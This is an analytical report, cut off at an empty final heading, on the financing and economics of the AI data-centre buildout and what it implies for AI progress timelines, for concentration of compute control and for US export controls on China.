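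### OpenAI's $750 billion

OpenAI has less revenue relative to its plans. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The figures come from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft.

OpenAI now expects to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has told colleagues she worries the company may be unable to pay for future contracts if revenue does not grow fast enough, according to Mint. To cover the $750 billion entirely from revenue in 2026–2030, OpenAI would have to nearly double its revenue every year, to about $380 billion in 2030.

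OpenAI's $750 billion budget is nevertheless consistent with its target of 30 GW. Altman's earlier figure of $1.4 trillion is $47 billion per gigawatt, roughly the full purchase price. But OpenAI mostly rents, so it pays for a site over many years, and much of the bill for sites that open in 2029 and 2030 would come due after 2030. If its capacity grows at a steady rate from 1.9 GW to 30 GW, it will use about 52 gigawatt-years of computing by the end of 2030. The budget would allow about $14 billion per gigawatt-year, enough to cover the $10 billion cost and leave the landlord a profit.

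### How suppliers finance their customers

Renting moves the borrowing to other companies. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. The landlords borrow to build, and their lenders rely on Anthropic's promise to pay rent. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade (TheZvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so some lenders want a stronger company to back that promise.

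Chipmakers have started to provide that backing. In Ohio, Nvidia guarantees the first 4.25 GW of OpenAI's campus. If OpenAI abandons its 20-year lease and no other tenant appears, Nvidia will reportedly cover SB Energy's losses. If SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia will pay any difference in value, up to $105 billion. Spread over the campus's full 8 GW, that maximum is about $13 billion per gigawatt, close to the cost of a site without its chips. Nvidia, which will supply the campus's chips, is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy.

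Broadcom has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will spend $63 billion on Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. For example, if $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose $13.75 billion. Broadcom's liability could reach about $43 billion.

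Broadcom also lets Anthropic cover lease payments with up to $42 billion of convertible notes instead of cash. The interest compounds, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). At 9%, $1 billion of rent postponed for five years grows to $1.54 billion. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and the same debt would grow to $1.84 billion.

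Other suppliers invest directly. Amazon has put $13 billion into Anthropic since 2023 and will lend it up to $15 billion as it reaches targets for computing capacity. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering. Some of this money returns to the suppliers to pay for chips and cloud services, so their sales look stronger than they would with outside customers alone.

Supplier finance can still make sense, because a chipmaker knows what its chips are worth, has cash, and can help a young company with real customers borrow more cheaply. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs such deals to compete with Nvidia.

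But Broadcom would probably have to pay just when AI demand was weak, its own sales were falling, and used chips were cheap. The ratings agency KBRA considers TPUs harder to lease again than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer customers can use them. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, points out that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

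### Are the hyperscalers running out of cash?

The IEA expects capital spending to rise 75% in 2026. Applied to Bloomberg Intelligence's 2025 figure of $371 billion, that gives about $650 billion, although the two sources may count different companies.

In June, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow is the money a business generates before it invests. Companies whose capital spending exceeds it must cover the difference, and any dividends, by using savings, borrowing or selling shares. As a group, the five companies can borrow a great deal, but their spending can no longer grow much faster than their cash flow without more outside money.

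Some of the income that Google, Amazon and Microsoft expect depends on OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $276 billion across all three companies. These commitments total about $664 billion over several years.

### The case for a bubble

The Bank of England warned in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread. It also considered share prices "stretched" on some measures and dependent on AI companies delivering the expected profits.

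The developers' customers have not made matching long-term commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its own obligations run for years. Some of its revenue is also fragile. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, probably including rival developers training on Claude's answers.

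Investors are also counting on a lot of growth. PitchBook (2026), a research firm, calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030. The company was worth about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, which would require roughly $700–900 billion at the same ratio. Yet its quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third.

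### The case that revenue is keeping pace

Even growth of 47% in three months would more than quadruple revenue in a year if it continued. Anthropic's revenue for each dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, so its sales have grown much faster than its computing bill. After the cost of serving customers, it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. Most of its computing went to research and internal use rather than to serving customers.

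TheZvi considers Anthropic profitable for the purposes that matter most, and notes that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. By June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion, so it had used only about $9 billion since its founding.

The strength of this case depends on whether Anthropic has to keep spending on research. It would be very profitable if it could cut training and keep its customers, but if they would soon switch to a better model, training is as necessary as serving them. Most of its large commitments are also still ahead. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects Anthropic to make profits within one or two quarters and then return to losses.

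Investors' enthusiasm is weaker evidence, because investors also rush to buy during bubbles. Orders for Anthropic's shares were nearly seven times the number on offer, even though technology stocks had fallen that week, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

The accounts show real demand for Anthropic's products, which many bubbles lack, but they don't show that demand will grow fast enough to pay for commitments several times as large as today's revenue. OpenAI's case is weaker because its costs in 2025 were 2.6 times its revenue.

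### If revenue growth halves

Suppose OpenAI's revenue grows just fast enough to pay for its $750 billion of computing. Suppose also that Anthropic's revenue rises from about $50 billion in 2026, which assumes a fourth quarter no better than the third, to $400 billion in 2030, near the middle of PitchBook's range. The table shows what happens if each growth rate falls by half, assuming that every gigawatt needs $12 billion of revenue a year.

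| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting revenue | $13 billion (2025) | $50 billion (2026) |
| Yearly growth, main case | 96% | 68% |
| Yearly growth, halved | 48% | 34% |
| 2030 revenue, main case | $380 billion | $400 billion |
| 2030 revenue, halved growth | $93 billion | $161 billion |
| Total revenue to 2030, halved growth | $247 billion | $455 billion |
| Computing payments to 2030 | $750 billion | $452 billion |
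| Capacity supported in 2030, main case | 32 GW | 33 GW |
| Capacity supported in 2030, halved growth | 8 GW | 13 GW |

Anthropic's totals start in October 2026 and OpenAI's in January 2026.

OpenAI's plan fails this test. Its revenue would support about a quarter of the 30 GW it wants, and it would have to raise about $500 billion from investors or lenders to pay for the computing it has budgeted. That is six times the amount raised in Anthropic's public offering, the largest in history. OpenAI's revenue has recently grown faster than 96% a year, so growth of 48% would be a sharp slowdown.

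Anthropic would be in less danger. Its revenue would roughly equal its payments for computing, so it would have to use its cash for staff, partner fees and other costs. It could probably keep its existing contracts until 2030 but would struggle to sign many more. In December 2025, when the company's commitments were far smaller, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it planned for a low-growth scenario that it expected to beat about 90% of the time.

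A slowdown would also make financing more expensive. Broadcom could charge Anthropic 13% instead of 9%, and Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Anthropic would then probably leave the agreements that are easiest to cancel, starting with SpaceX's.

Much of the capacity due by 2028 would still open, because owners have to finish a data centre to earn anything from it and can then find another tenant. But they would have to accept lower rents, and lenders would be slower to finance the sites planned for 2029 and 2030.

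## What would the plans mean for AI timelines?

Many forecasts of when AI will match people at mental work assume that computing keeps growing at close to its recent pace. Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. Todd gives it a better than even chance of arriving by 2035. If the sites planned for 2029 and 2030 open late, dates like this could slip too.

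### How computing becomes capability

A developer with more computing can train a larger model, run more experiments, let a model work longer on each task, or run more copies of it.

The gain from larger training runs is the easiest to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so that the algorithms stayed the same. Ten times as much training computation made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long (10^0.454). The gains levelled off slightly among the largest models, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

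The evidence from individual models is mixed. Anthropic's Mythos was well ahead of the trend, and Todd considers a larger pre-training run the leading explanation. But xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, and evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some observers suspect that xAI's algorithms were worse than its rivals'.

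Developers find better algorithms largely through experiments, and the gains from better algorithms multiply the gains from larger training runs. According to 80,000 Hours, algorithms improve about threefold a year and training computation grows about fourfold, so the combined yearly gain is the same as using 12 times the computing with unchanged algorithms.

Letting models work longer also helps. OpenAI found that its o1 model kept getting more accurate on coding problems when it could run for up to 100 times its usual time. OpenAI's models produced more than 100 billion tokens when they solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2026, which Todd equates to over 1,000 years of human thinking.

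According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found that these models improved two to three times as fast as others on three measures, though a fourth showed no acceleration. Developers increased reinforcement learning and computing per question at about the same time, so the effect of each is hard to measure.

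More copies of an AI model let a developer do more work at once. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future if they run on cheap models. But the 4.6-fold rise in the world's capacity to run agents in one year is unlikely to repeat every year. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's GB300 can handle eight times as much agent work as the older H200, but that the next generation will handle only about 2.2 times as much as the GB300. In a test with one real model, the GB300 managed about half of its calculated output.

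### The argument that growth must slow

Todd argues that the inputs to AI progress cannot keep multiplying much beyond 2030. Companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters that could in 2028 train a model with 100 times GPT-4's computation. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions. AI chips already use about half of the most advanced production capacity, so AI companies can double their supply only once more by displacing other customers.

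After that, growth would depend on new factories and lithography machines, which Todd thinks might allow only 20% more chips a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, computing grows by about 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3), which he rounds to 50%. Computing has recently grown three- to fivefold a year. He also estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so a tenfold increase from there would take 40% or more.

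Finding better algorithms also gets harder, so developers have needed more and more researchers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025. Todd expects two years' worth of progress to take three to five years if only the growth in computing slows. It could take five to seven if the research workforce also grows more slowly.

He concludes that AGI will probably either arrive by around 2030 or become much less likely in any given year after that. He puts roughly 40% on transformative AI within the next few years, 30% on slower progress that reaches it before 2036, and 30% on other outcomes, including much longer delays. He says these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points.

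In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much computation as the largest in September 2025. It expected this growth to last until 2030, but its figures imply a limit soon afterwards. A frontier run was using about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing, and the computation used per run was growing 4–5-fold a year while installed computing grew 2.3-fold. If runs stay the same length and their computation grows 4.5-fold a year, one run would need a quarter of the world's AI computing by early 2029 and all of it by early 2031.

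The largest developers can postpone this limit by taking a bigger share of the world's chips. Once they have most of the chips, their growth will depend on total production. Epoch AI points out that AI companies' capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production further would require dramatic economic changes.

Some of the recent growth also came from sources that the industry can use only once. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), chipmakers were already producing close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and could switch factories to AI chips. Reinforcement learning also had room to grow quickly because it used only a tiny part of training computation in 2024. It now uses most of that computation, so it can no longer grow much faster than the total.

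### Has the slowdown started?

Total computing has not slowed. It grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, slightly faster than the 2.3-fold that Epoch AI forecast.

The largest known training runs grew by a factor of 2.7 to 3.4 a year between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, more slowly than before. Todd attributes slower growth in pre-training to the discovery of more effective ways to use computing, so the slowdown does not necessarily mean that developers have hit a limit.

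Todd's argument about chips looks sound. If ASML makes 85 lithography machines in 2027 and 110 in each of the next two years, the number in use will grow by about 25% a year at first and 21% in 2029, close to his figure of 20%. His argument about money is weaker. He estimates that revenue from frontier AI reached about $100 billion a year in 2026 and was growing 5.5-fold annually, so a trillion-dollar cluster could become affordable if that growth lasted.

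The choice between AGI by 2030 and AGI much later also leaves out the possibilities in between. Even if computing grew by only 50% a year, it would increase 7.6-fold in five years. If it tripled each year, the same increase would take less than two years.

### How much would a slowdown delay AI?

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the delay with a model of how computing affects time horizon. In their model, time horizon depends on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use computing, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If time horizon and computing have both grown at steady rates, it follows that:

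growth in time horizon = c × growth in research computing

Growth here means the rate of doubling. If computing takes twice as long to double, so does time horizon. The constant c was close to 1 for OpenAI between 2018 and 2025 because computing and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate.

The researchers then applied OpenAI's forecast of its computing spending, as reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. Reaching 80% reliability on those tasks would take seven years longer than on the old trend. Harder goals are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth slows.

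The delays could be longer if larger AI models bring diminishing returns. In a version of the forecasting model that allows for this, AI becomes able to do week-long tasks seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the forecasting model makes little difference, since halving the growth of computing still cuts the growth of time horizon by 45%, compared with 50% without them.

These dates are outdated because OpenAI has raised its budget and AI has improved faster than the old trend. 80,000 Hours reports that time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. By September 2026, the best models could do three-hour tasks at 80% reliability. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 5.8 doublings from three hours. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach month-long tasks in August 2028.

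If growth halves at the start of 2028, the last 1.9 doublings would take eight months each, and AI would reach month-long tasks in the spring of 2029. The delay would be about eight months instead of seven years, because so few doublings would remain. Tasks that take a person a year (2,000 hours) would slip by nearly two years, from late 2029 to the second half of 2031.

This update assumes that the faster trend would otherwise continue. It also raises doubts about the model, which can explain the faster doubling only if research computing sped up too. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted a milder slowdown from limits on computing because companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms.

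### Three cases to 2030

OpenAI's target of 30 GW can illustrate what the plans mean for training. If the target refers to IT power, as the company's figure of 1.9 GW for the end of 2025 probably does, steady growth towards it would give OpenAI about 2.5 GW in mid-2026 and 5.7 GW at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, OpenAI reaches 30 GW in the first case below and 15 GW in the second. In the third, it stops adding capacity and buying chips at the end of 2027.

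If GPT-6 Astra trained on 100,000 GB200s for 100 days, it used about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP and 8% of OpenAI's mid-2026 capacity. A future run could use the same share, or perhaps as much as a quarter, which would be half of the computing OpenAI has been giving to research. The calculation again assumes 100 days at 40% utilisation, with new chips becoming 40% more efficient each year. For a quarter of 30 GW:

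7.5 GW × 8.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP per GW × 1.4⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP

| Case | IT power in 2030 | Run using 8% | Run using 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans met | 30 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP (46 times GPT-6 Astra) | 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP (140 times) |
| Half met | 15 GW | 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP (23 times) | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (70 times) |
| Growth stalls at the end of 2027 | 5.7 GW | 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP (3 times) | 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP (10 times) |

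Even if OpenAI meets its plans, its largest training run will probably grow more slowly than in the past. A 140-fold increase by the end of 2030 is about threefold a year, compared with 4.2-fold historically. Using all 30 GW for one run would only raise the rate to 4.1-fold. Epoch AI's projection of a thousandfold increase implies a run of about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. OpenAI could get close to that by using a quarter of its capacity for 200 days.

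Building only half the planned capacity would not delay AI by much. In the first case, the largest feasible training run doubles every seven or eight months, so half the capacity would set OpenAI back by about that long.

A stall would be much more serious. By 2030 the largest run would be about a fourteenth of its size in the first case. If time horizon kept pace with computing, as it did for OpenAI until 2025, AI could handle only tasks about a fourteenth as long. The gap would widen every year. OpenAI could partly offset this by putting new chips in its existing buildings, which would allow a run about 26 times as large as GPT-6 Astra's by 2030. AI timelines therefore depend more on whether construction keeps growing than on how many announced projects fail.

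### Could better algorithms replace missing chips?

Some frontier models already need relatively little training computation. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, which is a fifth of Grok 4's total. A reply to the post noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. At the utilisation assumed above, about 5,800 GB200s drawing 12 MW in total could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

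But Anthropic used far more computing than this to work out how to train those models. If it had stopped adding chips, it could not have run as many experiments and might have found fewer improvements.

Some algorithms also help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer whose computing stopped growing would miss later gains of this kind, so past progress in algorithms could overstate what is possible with fixed hardware. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their training runs barely grow in that time.

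### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest evidence that AI progress can speed up without a faster buildout comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. The researchers spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI.

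METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It also saw no sign that a bottleneck in computing, data or algorithms would stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion. Its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

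Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to verify, so they may exaggerate the improvement. Staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In an earlier analysis of code produced by Anthropic's staff, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that, if the code was as good as before, an eightfold increase in merged code implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

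METR's findings do not show that Anthropic could have made the same progress with a fixed number of chips. Its training computation kept growing, though no faster than before, and the AI that helps its researchers also runs on chips.

For existing capacity to be enough, AI labour would have to make up for the missing experiments. Ho and Whitfill's 2025 estimates for OpenAI, which Whitfill and colleagues cite, suggest that doubling research labour with fixed computing makes algorithms about 1.56 times as efficient (2^(0.67 × 0.95)). If better algorithms let a company run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips, that 1.56-fold gain would lead to a second gain of about 1.33-fold, and later gains would keep shrinking towards nothing unless the company added chips. However, these estimates come from a period when people did the research. AI researchers that became more skilled as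 well as more numerous could keep the process going.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. METR's evidence supports a faster pace but not yet such a short timeline, because Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant.

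### Pauses, regulation and lawsuits

Companies or governments could also slow AI development even if chips are plentiful. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported him, while Nvidia's Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express.

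In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 because of cybersecurity risks (Hashim, 2026, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*). A delay like this postpones revenue but does not stop a company from training its next model. A court order or law against training frontier models would have a much larger effect, because developers could then use their data centres only to run existing models.

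If construction continued during a pause, developers would have more computing when the pause ended. In the first of the three cases, a training run after a one-year pause could be about three times as large as the last one before it. A national moratorium on AI data centres, which the Democratic congressman Frank Pallone has proposed, would prevent this build-up but still allow training at existing sites.

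Any pause also needs enforcement. Inspectors can find a gigawatt campus from satellite images, but a 12 MW cluster would be much easier to hide. The less computing a dangerous model needs, the less useful it is to monitor only the largest sites.

### Which forecasts depend most on the buildout?

Forecasts for 2027 and 2028 depend less on new gigawatts of computing than forecasts for later years do, because most of the sites they assume are already operating or under construction. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can fully automate coding between about 2027 and 2030. A shortage of chips could delay this, but the date depends more on how much AI speeds up research.

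Forecasts of the largest training runs in 2030 depend almost completely on the buildout, as do the delays that Whitfill and colleagues calculated. Todd's slower path, in which AI reaches these abilities in the early 2030s, also depends on it, because developers would need computing to keep growing for several more years.

Widespread use of AI may need even more capacity than inventing it. Todd calculates that frontier AI revenue would reach $10 trillion a year around 2030 if recent growth continued, and he thinks AI earning that much would probably be close to AGI. At Anthropic's recent revenue of about $19 billion per gigawatt, earning $10 trillion would take more than 500 GW. The IEA's forecast implies a range that tops out at 120 GW for the whole world. With that much capacity, AI companies would have to earn about $83 billion per gigawatt, more than four times what Anthropic earns now.

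## Who would control the computing?

Governments, owners and users share control over a limited supply of computing. The government of the country where the chips are can regulate them, their owner decides who may rent them, and the company using them decides which models to train and run. Control can become more concentrated at one of these levels without changing much at the others.

### Shares by country, owner and user

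The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at about 25%, or 5 million H100-equivalents, and all Chinese companies together at just over 5%. Epoch AI bases these estimates mainly on chip sales. Its data on individual sites cover only about 46% of world capacity.

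The two figures for China probably differ in part because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates these at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about 3% of the world total, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Counting chips by user changes the ranking. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

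| AI developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% confidence interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

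The five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million in operation by the main estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI was probably the largest user but owned almost none of the chips it used. Google owned nearly three times as much computing as OpenAI used, but about half of it went to Google's cloud business, and Google used some of the rest to choose which adverts and videos to show people.

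### Has control become more concentrated?

Ownership has become more concentrated. The five companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's ownership figures end there, but the companies kept raising their spending. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that they would spend about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance.

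Use has become more concentrated too. OpenAI had about 6% of the computing in all the AI chips sold by the end of 2024, and 9% a year later. Some analysts expected it to have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. If it has 5 GW and Anthropic has 3.5 GW, the two companies use about a quarter of the world's IT power for AI, up from 16% a year earlier. The world total is so uncertain that their share could be from 16% to 42%.

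The split between countries has changed less. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. Epoch AI's estimates for the United States and China are both lower, but they cover a longer period and use a different method, so the difference is weak evidence that the split changed.

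OpenAI and Anthropic could soon use most of the world's AI computing. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, they start with 20% and their share grows by a third each year, reaching 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

### Why gigawatt plans favour a few buyers

Suppliers want commitments years before a site earns any revenue, and Nvidia got ahead of Google at TSMC by ordering first. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. A supplier short of chips has good reason to favour a customer who will order billions of dollars' worth again next year.

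Power contracts have a similar effect. Under minimum charges like the one Texas is considering, a company would have to pay for a gigawatt before it has customers, which would be much harder for a small AI company than for Microsoft.

Companies that cannot order in advance have to pay the market price. By May 2026, GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. CNAS warns that rising chip costs could price out researchers and scientists.

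### What spreads control

Rental markets do the most to spread control among AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic owned few chips and reached the frontier by renting from cloud companies. A newcomer with enough money could do the same, although it would have to compete with customers that rent whole data centres.

Running finished models does not require a giant site, or one close to its users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. Companies can therefore run models wherever they find 50 MW of power. More landlords and more countries can host these sites, but one developer can still rent all of them.

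In-house chips weaken Nvidia's position and strengthen Google's. Google owns more AI computing than anyone else, mainly because of its own chips. Its TPUs account for almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents.

Anyone with enough chips can run a capable open-weight model without the developer's permission, because the developer has published its parameters. Chinese open-weight models are often among the most used on OpenRouter, a service that offers many models, according to Heffernan. Smaller models are also catching up with older large ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

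Falling costs and open-weight models make existing AI abilities more widely available. They do much less to help smaller developers train the next frontier model, because the largest developers can apply the same efficiency gains to far more chips. On balance, control became more concentrated between 2024 and 2026, even as many more people gained access to good models.

### Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors

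Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX supply Anthropic with computing and develop their own AI models. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic.

At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus in Indiana provided Anthropic with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, roughly 40% of the computing Anthropic used. A dispute with Amazon could have badly disrupted Anthropic's work. But Amazon had filled the campus with its own Trainium2 chips, and few other customers could have taken over so many of them at short notice.

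SpaceX's decision to rent out Colossus 1 is more surprising, because the site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, half as much computing as SpaceX's AI division used at the end of 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. SpaceX can end the agreement from early 2027, so it could take the chips back if it needed them for its own models.

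Google has to make the same choice within one company, because Google DeepMind cannot use a TPU that Anthropic is renting. In return, Google receives rent and, as an investor, gains if Anthropic does well.

Anthropic's best protection is that it has several suppliers and would be an expensive customer to lose. However, it cannot move its work between them quickly, because Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips need different software. Cloud companies also sell access to Claude through their own services, which Epoch AI estimates would add about 25% to Anthropic's computing if counted.

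As long as demand for Claude keeps growing, Anthropic and its suppliers both lose if their relationship breaks down. If Anthropic's revenue stalled, it would still owe the minimum payments, and its suppliers would have much more power over it.

### How export controls limit China

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed the rules to allow case-by-case sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the change could allow exports of up to a million chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against such sales. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

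Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing and a third of the computing it could use to train the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to 1.2 million H100s, about as much as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Most of the known overseas capacity with likely Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia.

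On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires suppliers to have a licence to provide chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain one. The rule treats data centres that refuse to answer questions about their customers as possible violators. It also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exemption for American buyers whose suppliers report the shipments.

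The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank and suggest content. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If officials interpret the exemption broadly, much of the capacity at those sites could remain available.

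ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 percentage points of China's rented computing blocked by the rule would set back China's supply of frontier computing by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in ChinaTalk's title would therefore require blocking a little over half of the rentals. Enforcement is uncertain. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and is under criminal investigation over their diversion to China.

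Chinese developers should lag less in model quality than in computing, because they can train on the answers of American models, a method called distillation. Heffernan cites an IFP analysis in which a 16-fold advantage in training computation would give American developers a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers could make up roughly half of that lead through distillation.

### Would stricter controls help?

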